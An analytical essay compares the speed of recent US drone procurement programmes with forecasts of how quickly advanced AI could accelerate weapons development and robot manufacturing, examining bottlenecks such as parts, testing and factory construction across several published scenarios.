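The United States now plans to buy fewer drones than it did at the start. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a plan to buy about 340,000 drones over two years for $1 billion, or $2,900 each on average. In *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, West and Metz (2026) told the Senate they intended to buy over 200,000, which Ukraine makes in about five weeks, by January 2028 for $1.1 billion, or up to $5,500 each.

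The Pentagon chooses the drones through competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly and score each model. It asked companies for proposals in December 2025, according to the Drone Dominance Program, and 25 competed in February and early March. Metz, the programme manager, then promised 30,000 drones within five months, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026).

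By June, companies had shipped about 3,000 drones and the military had accepted 1,040, all from one manufacturer, Neros, according to Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). By 25 August they had delivered 13,440, less than half the number Metz had promised. Only three of the eleven winners had completed their orders, Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reports. The programme's public tracker showed only 22,320 drones on order, although Metz had said in a Department of War release that the Pentagon had ordered 30,000. ("Department of War" is now a secondary name for the Department of Defense.)

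| | Replicator | Drone Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2023 | July 2025 |
| First systems chosen | After 4 months | After 8 months |
| First deliveries | After 9 months | After about 11 months |
| Latest public count | Hundreds after 22 months | 13,440 after 13 months |
| Target | Thousands by August 2025 | Over 200,000 by January 2028 |
| Budget | About $1 billion | $1.1 billion |

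Between the June and August counts, companies delivered roughly 4,000 to 5,500 drones a month. To deliver 200,000 by January 2028, they would need to average about 11,500 a month from August on, two to three times as many. That looks achievable for a young industry, though the timing of the orders makes it harder. The Pentagon planned to order about 60,000 drones after the second Gauntlet, held in August 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). The fourth and last Gauntlet is due around the second half of 2027. If the largest order follows it, as planned, companies will probably still be building many of those drones in 2028.

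Inside Unmanned Systems infers that a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts delayed the deliveries. West and Metz had warned in February that parts makers might struggle. American law restricts Chinese parts in military drones, and Chinese companies hold more than 90% of the world market for small non-military drones, according to Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee. Wicker said American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones.

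Some drones were delayed after delivery. UDD, an American company linked to F-Drones, a mass producer with wartime experience in Ukraine, had delivered all 2,000 of its drones by late August, but the tracker listed every one as awaiting inspection. Inspectors may have found faulty or forbidden parts, or the paperwork may have been slow. In either case, UDD had built the drones faster than the Pentagon could accept them.

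The drones also need explosives. The Pentagon ran a separate contest for warheads that would fit any company's drone and announced its preferred ones in June 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*). The first drones were already arriving by then, and squads could train with them, but the number delivered by June was a poor guide to how many armed drones the military could use.

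### What changed in wartime

The United States began major combat operations against Iran a few days before the March hearing, which provides a rough test of how much a war speeds up the fielding of new weapons. The military already had a new long-range attack drone called LUCAS, copied from Iran's Shahed-136. American commanders announced the first LUCAS squadron in the Middle East on 3 December 2025, and the squadron was using the drones in combat about three months later.

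In 2026, up to early November, the Pentagon sent the U.S. Central Command region more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, at a cost of about $782 million. The figures come from a Pentagon press release reprinted in Seapower Magazine as *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The release doesn't break down the 24,000 counter-drone systems by type, so they could include many small, simple devices.

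Without those, the Pentagon delivered about 140 drones and vessels a month. Even if Replicator's "hundreds" meant 900, it delivered only about 70 a month over the 13 months after May 2024. Wartime deliveries were therefore at least twice as fast. Replicator probably accounts for some of the increase, because it had already brought in suppliers and sorted out contracts.

The contrast is larger for defences against drones. The Pentagon devoted a second round of Replicator to these in September 2024 but did not announce the first purchase until January 2026. It then delivered the 24,000 systems to the Middle East within the year.

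Some delays remained even during the war. In June 2026 the Army gave Griffon Aerospace a $68 million contract for larger drones to support the war, with delivery due by the end of March 2027. But Iran was not threatening to conquer the United States, and a country in Ukraine's position would presumably accept more risk and move faster.

### Which delays would shrink under threat

The delays before an order occur mostly in peacetime. Congress can pass an emergency budget in days if enough members are frightened. Even without a war, Hicks's team cut approval times from a year or more to four months. The first Drone Dominance orders came eight months after Hegseth's memo, but some of that time was spent on a competition that gave the military evidence about which drones worked. In an emergency, the military could order several models at once and stop buying the bad ones.

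In a war with Iran, Congress could lift the restrictions on Chinese parts, and American companies could buy motors from China almost immediately. In a war with China, lifting them would achieve little because China could stop selling the parts. The United States would then need its own motor and battery factories, which would take time to build even under threat. The Pentagon has already offered Performance Drone Works, an Alabama manufacturer, an $800 million loan to produce drone parts. Larger machines take longer to field. The Air Force aims to have 500 of its first uncrewed combat jets by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). These jets are far more complex than a drone that costs a few thousand dollars, so Drone Dominance is a poor guide to how quickly a country could build them in an emergency.

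Inspection and testing would probably shrink too. GAO reports that staff cuts since May 2025 have limited how closely the Pentagon's weapons-testing office can oversee programmes. Some of its officials fear that the armed services could use a faster buying route to avoid certain realistic tests. Skipping tests gets weapons to units sooner, but soldiers may then discover the faults in combat.

The competitions suggest that frequent trials help designers as well as buyers. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% of the drones flew 10 kilometres. About six months later, all 11 models that operators evaluated at long range flew 15 kilometres. The comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because the second Gauntlet had a separate long-range category and companies could enter drones built for it.

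To control a mixed group of drones and boats, a commander needs software that lets machines from different companies share positions and targets, and keep working when an enemy jams their radios. The Pentagon made this a priority of a second set of Replicator purchases, which Hicks approved in summer 2024, and chose seven software companies. That left about a year to make the software work on machines the Pentagon had begun choosing six months earlier.

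There is little public evidence about how that went. The Congressional Research Service says swarming, in which machines coordinate their actions without human direction, would probably need further advances in AI or communications. The magazine Responsible Statecraft reports that technical problems persisted at the deadline but gives no details. In December 2025 the American commander in the Pacific said his forces were exercising with Replicator and making progress, but the exercises are secret. A war would provide urgency and much better data, but it would also give the enemy a reason to keep changing its jamming, so the software might never be finished.

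Training a unit on a new drone seems quick, judging by the three months Replicator took from first delivery to first trained units. Reorganising an army around drones takes longer. The Army closed an experimental drone battalion less than a year after creating it, and members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation (Sampson 2026, *The Army shut down a specialized drone unit*). Army officials answered that drones belong at every level of the force, not in one special unit (Sampson 2026, *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones*). Navy officials told GAO that nobody had formally settled who was responsible for what in robotic and autonomous systems, which kept causing confusion.

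Armies at war have to settle such arguments sooner. General Steven Marks, who leads the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, told senators that Russia had built a new command structure, called Rubicon, for its drone war. The United States plans to set up its own command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, four years after Replicator began.

### A baseline for AI forecasts

People designed, ordered, inspected and distributed most of these weapons, so the programmes are a baseline for how long fielding takes now. A country with far more capable AI might field weapons much faster.

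Drone Dominance gives an idea of how much faster AI could make the process. The Pentagon ordered nothing in the first eight of the program's 13 months. If AI had helped officials write the rules, compare the drones and place orders within one month, and the later steps had taken just as long, the same 13,440 drones would have arrived in about six and a half months. Halving the time after the orders as well would have cut the total to under four months, but only if companies could get motors and batteries twice as fast.

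AI could also speed up design. Companies in Drone Dominance are supposed to work with front-line testing units to improve their drones every week or month, and an AI could suggest changes every day.

The baseline could also be too optimistic for some weapons in the forecasts, because neither programme had to invent a new kind of weapon. LUCAS is a copy of an existing drone, and thousands of small attack drones had already been used effectively in Ukraine before Hegseth signed his memo.

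In October 2026 Hegseth asked for $50 billion to produce autonomous and robotic systems on a much larger scale (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). That is about 45 times the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance budget. If the smaller sum was enough to cause a shortage of parts, the larger one would at first raise prices more than output, unless much of it went into factories for motors, batteries and chips.

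## New kinds of weapons: how far research and testing can be compressed

Some forecasts include weapons that nobody has invented, whereas neither the MRAP programme nor Drone Dominance had to invent a new kind of weapon. In *AI 2027*, an AI promises such weapons within months, though they would first need research and testing.

### A century of progress in a decade

The best-known argument that AI could shorten this work is in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military advances into less than a decade. If the twentieth century had gone that fast, armies would have moved from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years. Supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles would have followed a couple of years later, then stealth aircraft. Aschenbrenner expects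 robot armies, drone swarms and new weapons of mass destruction, some a thousand times as destructive as existing weapons.

His reasoning starts with AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that by 2027 the available chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and soon at 10 to 100 times human speed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people.) That would be at least a million times the research effort of a leading laboratory in 2024. But he expects AI progress to become only about ten times faster, because the researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for experiments.

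The factor of ten is Aschenbrenner's judgement. He finds it hard to believe that so many researchers couldn't get ten times as much out of the same chips. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that most projects could be done with a third to a tenth of the computing if researchers avoided bugs and ran only the most informative experiments.

He then extends the argument to every other field. He thinks a billion superintelligent scientists and engineers could do the next century's research in years. Doing it in a decade would again be a tenfold speed-up, but here he doesn't estimate how much experiments would slow the work. He had started with AI research because it happens on computers and avoids most physical bottlenecks, which a missile programme can't avoid. He allows that robotics might cause a few years of delay, partly because physical tests are slower than simulated ones. A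 similar delay for weapons would take up a large part of the decade.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage such progress could bring. The American-led coalition, which he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology, won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. At ten times the normal pace, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two to three years, which fits his claim that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead was.

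However, the coalition's lead was in weapons that its troops already had and knew how to use. Suppose one country reaches superintelligence two years before its rival, and each then needs four years to turn its first designs into fielded weapons. The leader still fields its weapons two years earlier, but by then the rival has had superintelligence for two years and has probably spent some of that time on countermeasures.

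### Faster science and slow submarines

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) also use a factor of ten in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes submarine-detection technology advance ten times as fast. By 2040 it would have reached the level that ordinary progress would reach in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. Before the last one is first deployed, detection technology would be fifty years ahead of the level expected when that submarine retires, which the figures imply is around 2080.

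The paper assumes the tenfold speed-up without deriving it. Pruet and colleagues write that the case for AI speeding up science gets stronger every day, but that nobody has a sound way to project the effect. They cite Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, also a tenfold speed-up. They contrast this with a warning from the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan that AI could slow science down. If AI makes good predictions from wrong theories, researchers might keep those theories for longer.

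The submarine example also compares scientific knowledge with equipment in service. To threaten the submarines, a navy would have to turn the science into working sensors, test them at sea and install them over large areas of ocean. AI could also help the submarines' designers make them harder to find. But the warning to planners doesn't depend on the full tenfold speed-up. Even if the sensors took 15 years to build after 2040, the last submarine would still have about 25 years of service left.

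### When only the thinking speeds up

Dividing the time a technology would normally need by the speed of the AI would give the right estimate if everything sped up equally, including the experiments. *the future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses roughly this method. It supposes that people could develop molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating space probes within 500 years, and concludes that superhuman AI working 100 times faster might need about five.

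Suppose a weapons programme normally takes ten years, with six years of design and four of building and testing. If AI makes design a hundred times faster, the six years shrink to about three weeks. The programme still takes just over four years, so it is only about two and a half times as fast as before. In general, if design becomes *d* times faster and building and testing *p* times faster, the programme takes

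6/*d* + 4/*p* years.

| Speed of design | Building and testing as now | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 years | 8 years | 7 years |
| 10 times faster | 4.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 100 times faster | 4.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| Instant | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |

Speeding up design a hundredfold instead of tenfold saves only about six months, and infinitely fast design would save just three more weeks. To finish the programme in one year, the pace of a century of progress in a decade, the builders and testers would have to work a little over four times as fast as now.

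The balance between design and testing varies widely between weapons. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a large advantage. Such a weapon could be software for breaking into an enemy's computers. An AI can test an attack on a copy of the target's software and get the result in seconds, so faster thinking speeds up almost all the work. Aschenbrenner also lists hacking among the reasons a lead of only a few months might be decisive. A superintelligence's first new weapons would therefore probably need no factory, and their timing is poor evidence of when new missiles or robots would arrive.

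### Getting more from each test

The four years of building and testing also include a lot of thinking. Suppose the programme spends them on eight six-month rounds. In each, engineers take two months to build prototypes, one month to test them, and three months to work out what went wrong and change the design. The table shows the effect of adding one improvement at a time.

| Improvement | Rounds | Length of each | Total |
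|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 months | 48 months |
| AI analyses results and changes the design almost instantly | 8 | 3 months | 24 months |
| Simulation and parallel prototypes halve the number of rounds | 4 | 3 months | 12 months |
| Workshops build prototypes twice as fast | 4 | 2 months | 8 months |

Including three weeks for the original design, the ten-year programme now takes less than nine months, so physical testing does not rule out a tenfold speed-up. The first improvement is the safest assumption because it requires little more than fast thinking, and it alone would cut the programme to about two years. The other two improvements depend on what engineers can simulate and how quickly workshops can make new parts.

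*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, makes the best case for cutting the number of rounds of testing. It accepts that experiments and equipment would slow research down, but argues that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most useful test, getting as much data from it as possible, analysing the results, and re-examining old data. Physical tests would become the scarce resource, so governments and companies would have a strong incentive to pay for more of them.

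This is persuasive for tests that people now run badly or wastefully. Engineers might test ten fixes on ten prototypes in the same week instead of fixing one fault at a time. They would need ten times as many prototypes, and perhaps more test ranges and instruments, but a government that feared losing a war would probably pay for them.

Running tests in parallel doesn't shorten the longest one. *AI 2027* imagines undersea drones that follow enemy submarines. If such a drone has to work for three months without maintenance, a full trial takes three months. A navy could learn more by testing a hundred at once, but it would still need ten weeks to find a fault that appears in the tenth week. Accelerated wear tests, like those for robot hands, help only if they make parts fail the same way they would at sea.

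*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists robotics and materials science among the fields where good simulations could often replace experiments, and expects less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. The more novel a weapon is, however, the less simulation can be trusted to replace its tests. Engineers can simulate a new version of a familiar drone well because they have data from many flights. For a machine unlike anything that exists, they may not know which effects the simulation has to include, and would need the first few tests to find out.

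This makes it much easier to shorten the development of an improved version of an existing weapon than of the completely new kinds of weapon that Aschenbrenner considers more important. An AI aiming for quick results might avoid designs that need a long trial or a material nobody has made, and accept a less impressive weapon that is ready two years sooner.

### How hard are the weapons to invent?

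A ten-year programme is only an example, and nobody knows how long human engineers would take to develop most of the new weapons in the forecasts. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026), an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, argues that forecasters have neglected this question. Denain also co-wrote the study of robot production.

The essay responds to claims like one by Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light within a year or two. Denain and Ho find one part of such claims quite plausible, that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. The other part is that enough very good AI workers could then build almost anything in a couple of years. Whether they could depends on how hard the technology is, which Denain and Ho say hardly anyone has tried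 to find out.

Denain and Ho propose that some researchers choose one technology, define it exactly, and estimate how long it would take to develop, given stated assumptions about what the AI can do, how many copies there are and what machines they control. The only public example they know of is a study by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in a matter of weeks. Denain and Ho would like similar studies of other technologies, with the assumptions about the AI varied to show how much the answer changes.

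Economic models don't predict when a particular weapon would exist. AI might raise world output a hundredfold, but Denain and Ho point out that nobody could infer the weapon's date from that growth.

Denain and Ho cite two successes to answer the objection that nobody can usefully analyse a technology so far in advance. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. Denain and Ho admit that they picked cases that suit their argument.

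These cases are good evidence that calculation can show what is possible, but much weaker evidence that it can predict how long something will take, which is the last step of the proposed method. Tsiolkovsky's equation did not imply the 41-year delay that followed, much of which came from how little anyone was willing to spend on rockets. A superintelligent adviser might have raised that spending sooner than it changed the engineering.

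In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to writers who expect slower change, the AI Futures Project predicts that AI will improve itself until any such calculation of what AI can't do is "moot". This is somewhat persuasive when the calculation assumes today's methods, since a better engineer might find a quicker one, but less so when the delay is the time a sea trial takes.

Denain and Ho partly answer this by starting with AI whose abilities people can describe. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But if the calculation shows that expert-level AIs would fail, a superintelligence might still succeed.

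The best general reply to their essay is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which came out sixteen months earlier. It argues that research effort would grow so much that the difficulty of individual technologies would hardly matter. It estimates that a century of progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold rise in research effort, and raises this to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. Even in its conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

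The margin is enormous, but the method assumes that more thinking can always make up for slower experiments. In the example with four fixed years of testing, the tests would still take four years even if effort rose ten-million-fold. The paper also notes that a century of progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could offset slow progress in medicine. That is reasonable for technology as a whole, but progress in other fields doesn't shorten the tests for a particular missile.

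### How long three weapons took

Past weapons programmes show how long development took when human engineers did all the work. The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb had nearly unlimited support from the American government, while the Mark 14 torpedo was a more ordinary peacetime project.

| Weapon | Work started | First full test or delivery | First used in war | Ready for dependable service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
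| Atomic bomb | 1942 | July 1945 | August 1945 | 1949 |
| Hydrogen bomb | January 1950 | November 1952 | Never | 1954 |
| Mark 14 torpedo | 1931 | 1938 | December 1941 | Autumn 1943 |

The starting dates are when the US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project, when President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, and when the Navy began developing the torpedo. The atomic bomb took three years from the Army's takeover, but about six and a half from the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938.

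Aschenbrenner cites the hydrogen bomb to show how quickly weapons can improve. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima seven years earlier. But the 1952 test used an experimental device that could not serve as a weapon, and the first usable bombs took more than another year. The atomic bombs of 1945 were also close to prototypes. Specialists had to assemble each one by hand, and a version suited to mass production entered service only in 1949. Getting from the decision to build to dependable service took about seven years for the atomic bomb and four for the hydrogen bomb.

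*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines history running ten times as fast, with about three months between the start of the atomic bomb project and Hiroshima. Superintelligent physicists might well have finished the theory in that time, but the project also had to build very large plants to make the bomb's materials. Its first full-scale reactor took nearly a year to build. At ten times the speed, the builders would have had about five weeks.

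The Manhattan Project gives some support to people who expect AI to need fewer tests. The physicists were so confident in one of its two bomb designs that the military used it at Hiroshima without a full test. They tested the other because they were less sure of it. A superintelligence might have good reason to be that confident in many more of its designs.

The US Navy's submarine torpedoes in World War II show the risk of testing too little. To save money, the Navy ran very few realistic tests before the war. When submarine crews began firing the torpedoes at Japanese ships in December 1941, many ran too deep or failed to explode. One fault hid another, and the Navy's experts at first blamed the crews. The Navy took about 21 months of war to find and fix the main problems. A few months of proper trials in the 1930s would probably have found most of them.

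An AI could have diagnosed the faults much faster from the crews' reports. But the delay was partly due to officials who didn't want to believe those reports, and a government that trusts its AI's simulations too much could dismiss such reports too. The table doesn't list the time spent thinking separately from the time spent building and testing, so we can't tell from it how much time AI would have saved. It does show that a weapon can take years to become dependable after its first successful test or first use.

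### Weapons that nobody can test in full

Some uses of a weapon can't be tested realistically. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a couple of years' lead could use better sensors, vast numbers of small drones and missile defences to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. The political scientist James Fearon argues that such an attack would be too complex to rely on without a real-world test, which is impossible. He also argues that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, or find other ways to deliver them (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection published by RAND, 2025).

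Engineers could test each drone and interceptor separately, and AI could simulate the whole attack millions of times. But the simulation would depend on guesses about what the enemy had hidden, and the standard of success is very high. Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. At the same rate, ten out of 1,000 nuclear warheads would get through. More interceptors could reduce that number, but nobody could be sure by how much before the war started.

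Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that what leaders believe about AI matters as much as what it can do, and that fear of a disarming strike could lead a country to attack first. A rival might therefore attack while the weapon is still a design, years before it works.

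## The forecasts on one clock, and the bottlenecks each counts

Much of the spread between the forecasts exists because they measure different things.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag | Who manages the buildout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | A million robots a month | 12 months (race ending) or 2–3 months (slowdown ending) | Superintelligent AI |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Full automation | Number of robots first doubles | About 1 year | AI as good as top humans |
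| Binder | Full automation | Energy output first doubles | 4–5 years | A planner that makes no mistakes |
| Denain and Rivière | A leap in robots' abilities | 5–10 million humanoids a year | 3 years | Ordinary human managers |
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence | A century of military progress | Under 10 years | Superintelligent AI |

Binder's forecast of four to five years is consistent with Davidson and Hadshar's one year, even though both count from full automation. Binder also estimates that each doubling takes about a year, but only after the United States has built up its machinery, metal and construction industries.

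### A common finishing line

The forecasts are easier to compare when measured between the same start and end points. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, and we measure the time until factories make a million robots a month. The forecast by Davidson, Hadshar and Binder also requires a date for full automation. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the *AI 2027* scenario, machines run most of the economy by about 2029, so mid-2029 is a reasonable if early choice.

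| Forecast | Factories reach a million robots a month |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | End of 2028 |
| Denain and Rivière | 2031, counting only humanoids |
| Davidson and Hadshar | 2030 or 2033, depending on the starting number |
| Binder | About 2033 |
| Aschenbrenner | No production figure |

The date for Denain and Rivière assumes that the leap in robots' abilities comes with superintelligence. Their plausible range for robot output at the end of 2030 is just below a million a month. Output would pass a million a month during 2031 if it kept growing at the rates they derive from past wars.

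Calculating a date from Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time requires knowing how many robots exist when the doubling begins. If there are ten million in mid-2029 and the number doubles every year, factories will be making a million robots a month by the spring of 2030, but if there are only one million, they won't reach that rate until 2033.

The planner in Binder's model makes only as many robots as growth requires, so Binder's date is not a limit on how fast a government could build them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* calls its growth rate a conservative lower bound for anyone who expects AI to improve technology as well as replace workers.

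Even on this clock, the production dates differ by up to five years, and the date in *AI 2027* is the earliest by more than a year.

### Sixty times as many in one year

Denain and Rivière expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. A million a month is 12 million a year, or 60 times as many. To get there in twelve months, output would have to double every

12/log₂(60) ≈ 2 months.

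In the slowdown ending, output reaches the same rate by mid-2028. To get there from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, it would have to double about once a month.

The starting figure looks reasonable so far. Counterpoint's count for the third quarter of 2026 works out to about 64,000 humanoids a year. If output then doubles every nine months, it will reach about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027. If it keeps doubling every six months, it will reach about 430,000. Even from 430,000 a year, reaching a million a month (12 million a year) by the end of 2028 would mean doubling every two and a half months.

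MRAP deliveries grew at this pace for most of a year, but on a far smaller scale and with steel diverted from other weapons programmes. Robot makers couldn't get enough precision gears by diverting them from other industries, because all of present output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Factories building a million humanoids a month would need 24 times that supply. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, but the scenario requires its increase about two years sooner.

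### What the million includes

The calculation treats every robot as a humanoid, but the million robots in *AI 2027* also include vehicles and assembly-line equipment. The scenario doesn't break down the total, and the result depends heavily on the share that are humanoids.

| Humanoids as a share of the million | Humanoids a year at the end of 2028 | Doubling time from 200,000 a year | Compared with present gear supply |
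|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 million | 2.0 months | 24 times |
| 50% | 6 million | 2.4 months | 12 times |
| 10% | 1.2 million | 4.6 months | 2.4 times |
| 4% | 480,000 | 9.5 months | About the same |

If 4% were humanoids, humanoid production could grow more slowly than it does today. If 10% were, it would have to grow somewhat faster than in recent years, and suppliers would have to expand a little more than they plan to.

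If drones are included, the world had already passed the target by 2025, when it made about 16 million of them, or 1.3 million a month. Most were ordinary consumer models, though, and the scenario counts only new kinds of robot. A superintelligence would have to design new drones and get factories to switch to them, but it would not need to create an industry of that size from nothing.

The target also looks easier because the scenario counts self-driving vehicles as robots, and the United States builds about a million cars a month. If a superintelligence made every new car drive itself, American plants could reach the target by adding sensors and computers to the cars they already make. These cars would help with military transport, but they would not provide any soldiers or factory workers.

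A forecast of "a million robots" means little for a war unless the forecaster also specifies what the robots can do, especially if they can be very small. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit in a single large aircraft hangar. At a million a month, making them would take more than 600 years, but a factory designed for such small machines might make them far faster.

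### Simpler robots from car plants

The AI 2027 team's estimate for converting a tenth of America's car factories works out to one robot per car. Counting by weight gives a much higher figure. Those factories produce about 200 million kilograms of cars a month, enough for 2.5 million robots at Todd's figure of 80 kilograms each. A million robots a month would need only 40% of that weight. The team doesn't explain the scenario's tenfold jump from 100,000 to a million robots a month, but this might be the reason.

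However, weight is a poor guide to the supply of gears. Replacing the legs with wheels could save some gears but would not be enough, because the gears typically used in elbows also limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Suppose a wheeled robot had two arms with simple grippers and needed only four large gears, of either the thigh or the elbow type. Current output of the two types would then supply 1.25 million robots a year, two and a half times the limit for humanoids but only about a tenth of the target. Most of the million would have to be machines with few or no precision gears, such as vehicles, drones and simple factory equipment.

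This makes the scenario's figure more believable, but it also makes the robot army less impressive. If a tenth of the robots were humanoids, factories would be making 100,000 humanoids a month at the end of 2028, and many of those would work in factories.

### Which bottlenecks each forecast counts

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander separates bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Alexander says *AI 2027* disputes the limits on AI progress, arguing that smarter researchers can get more out of the same computers. Someone could accept that argument and still doubt the dates for robots, because those also depend on the limits on automation.

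The next table covers only what happens after capable AI exists, so it leaves out Aschenbrenner's long discussion of chips and power for training AI. "Modelled" means an estimate of the bottleneck, even a rough one, affects the result. "Mentioned" means the forecaster discusses the bottleneck without estimating its effect. "Assumed away" means the forecaster treats the bottleneck as solved or leaves it out on purpose. The Forethought column covers both Davidson and Hadshar's paper and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

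| Bottleneck | *AI 2027* | Forethought | Binder | Denain and Rivière | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot ability | Mentioned | Assumed away | Assumed away | Assumed away | Mentioned |
| Factory construction | Modelled | Modelled | Modelled | Modelled | Absent |
| Parts | Mentioned | Mentioned | Modelled | Modelled | Absent |
| Energy and materials | Assumed away | Mentioned | Modelled | Absent | Absent |
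| Chips for robots | Absent | Assumed away | Modelled | Mentioned | Absent |
| Shift to capital goods | Mentioned | Assumed away | Modelled | Absent | Absent |
| Testing | Mentioned | Absent | Assumed away | Absent | Mentioned |
| Procurement and law | Assumed away | Mentioned | Assumed away | Absent | Mentioned |
| Training and organising troops | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Enemy attack or embargo | Mentioned | Mentioned | Assumed away | Absent | Mentioned |

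Some of these marks are judgement calls. *AI 2027* gets "modelled" for construction because it guesses that conversion would go five times faster than in the Second World War, but that guess is a much weaker basis for the mark than Binder's calculations.

Binder models the most bottlenecks but leaves out most of the work before production. In a comment under *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder says the model assumes the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is already finished. Denain and Rivière also start with a working robot. If robots still can't do most physical jobs when superintelligence arrives, both forecasts need extra time at the start.

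Binder's model also treats parts too coarsely to show a shortage of one kind of gear within a larger industry. Denain and Rivière can show such a shortage, but they don't examine where the steel and electricity would come from. The two approaches work best together, since parts are probably the tighter limit on building the first few million robots, while energy is probably the tighter limit once the economy is many times today's size.

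Chips could be a bottleneck at either stage. One commenter told Binder that they might become the main constraint after the fourth doubling, even if they were not a constraint at first. By then the economy would be 16 times as large, so a country could already have a very big robot army. Another commenter said that production of older chips is easier to expand than production of the most advanced ones, which is hard to increase much. Robots could use older chips to control their motors, but the AI directing them may need advanced ones.

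Binder's construction estimates held up in one useful check. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* replaces the average lags for buildings and equipment with separate lags for each industry. The growth rate rises only from 0.63 to 0.68 a year, which shortens the doubling time from 13 months to 12. A more serious problem is that the lags leave out the time needed to get permits.

According to Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder, however, roughly annual doubling would hold even under "heavy regulation". The model partly supports this once growth is under way, but long lags could delay the first doubling of energy output by years. Regulation could therefore affect a country's attempt to arm quickly far more than the economy's eventual growth rate.

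Enemy action gets less attention than one would expect in forecasts about an arms race. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow China's AI progress by 40%, but neither ending shows an enemy slowing the robot factories. Binder's model keeps foreign trade at its present level, and Denain and Rivière treat the world's parts as a single supply. A war between the United States and China would invalidate both assumptions.

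No forecast estimates how long troops would need to learn to use the new weapons, so none gives a date when armies could field them. Adding up the missing delays would overstate the lag, though, because many could overlap. For example, an army could train on the first thousand robots while factories made the next million.

### One year per doubling

*AI 2027*, Davidson and Hadshar, and Binder all say that an automated industry could double in about a year. The estimates have a shared history, so they don't independently confirm each other.

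*AI 2027* says it basically agrees with Forethought's treatment of the industrial explosion, and links to a section of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which was published in March 2025, two months before Davidson and Hadshar's paper. The section says output could double "every few years or even months", a range so wide that almost any plausible estimate would fall within it. The scenario's own figure also draws on its rough calculation of how long a car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars.

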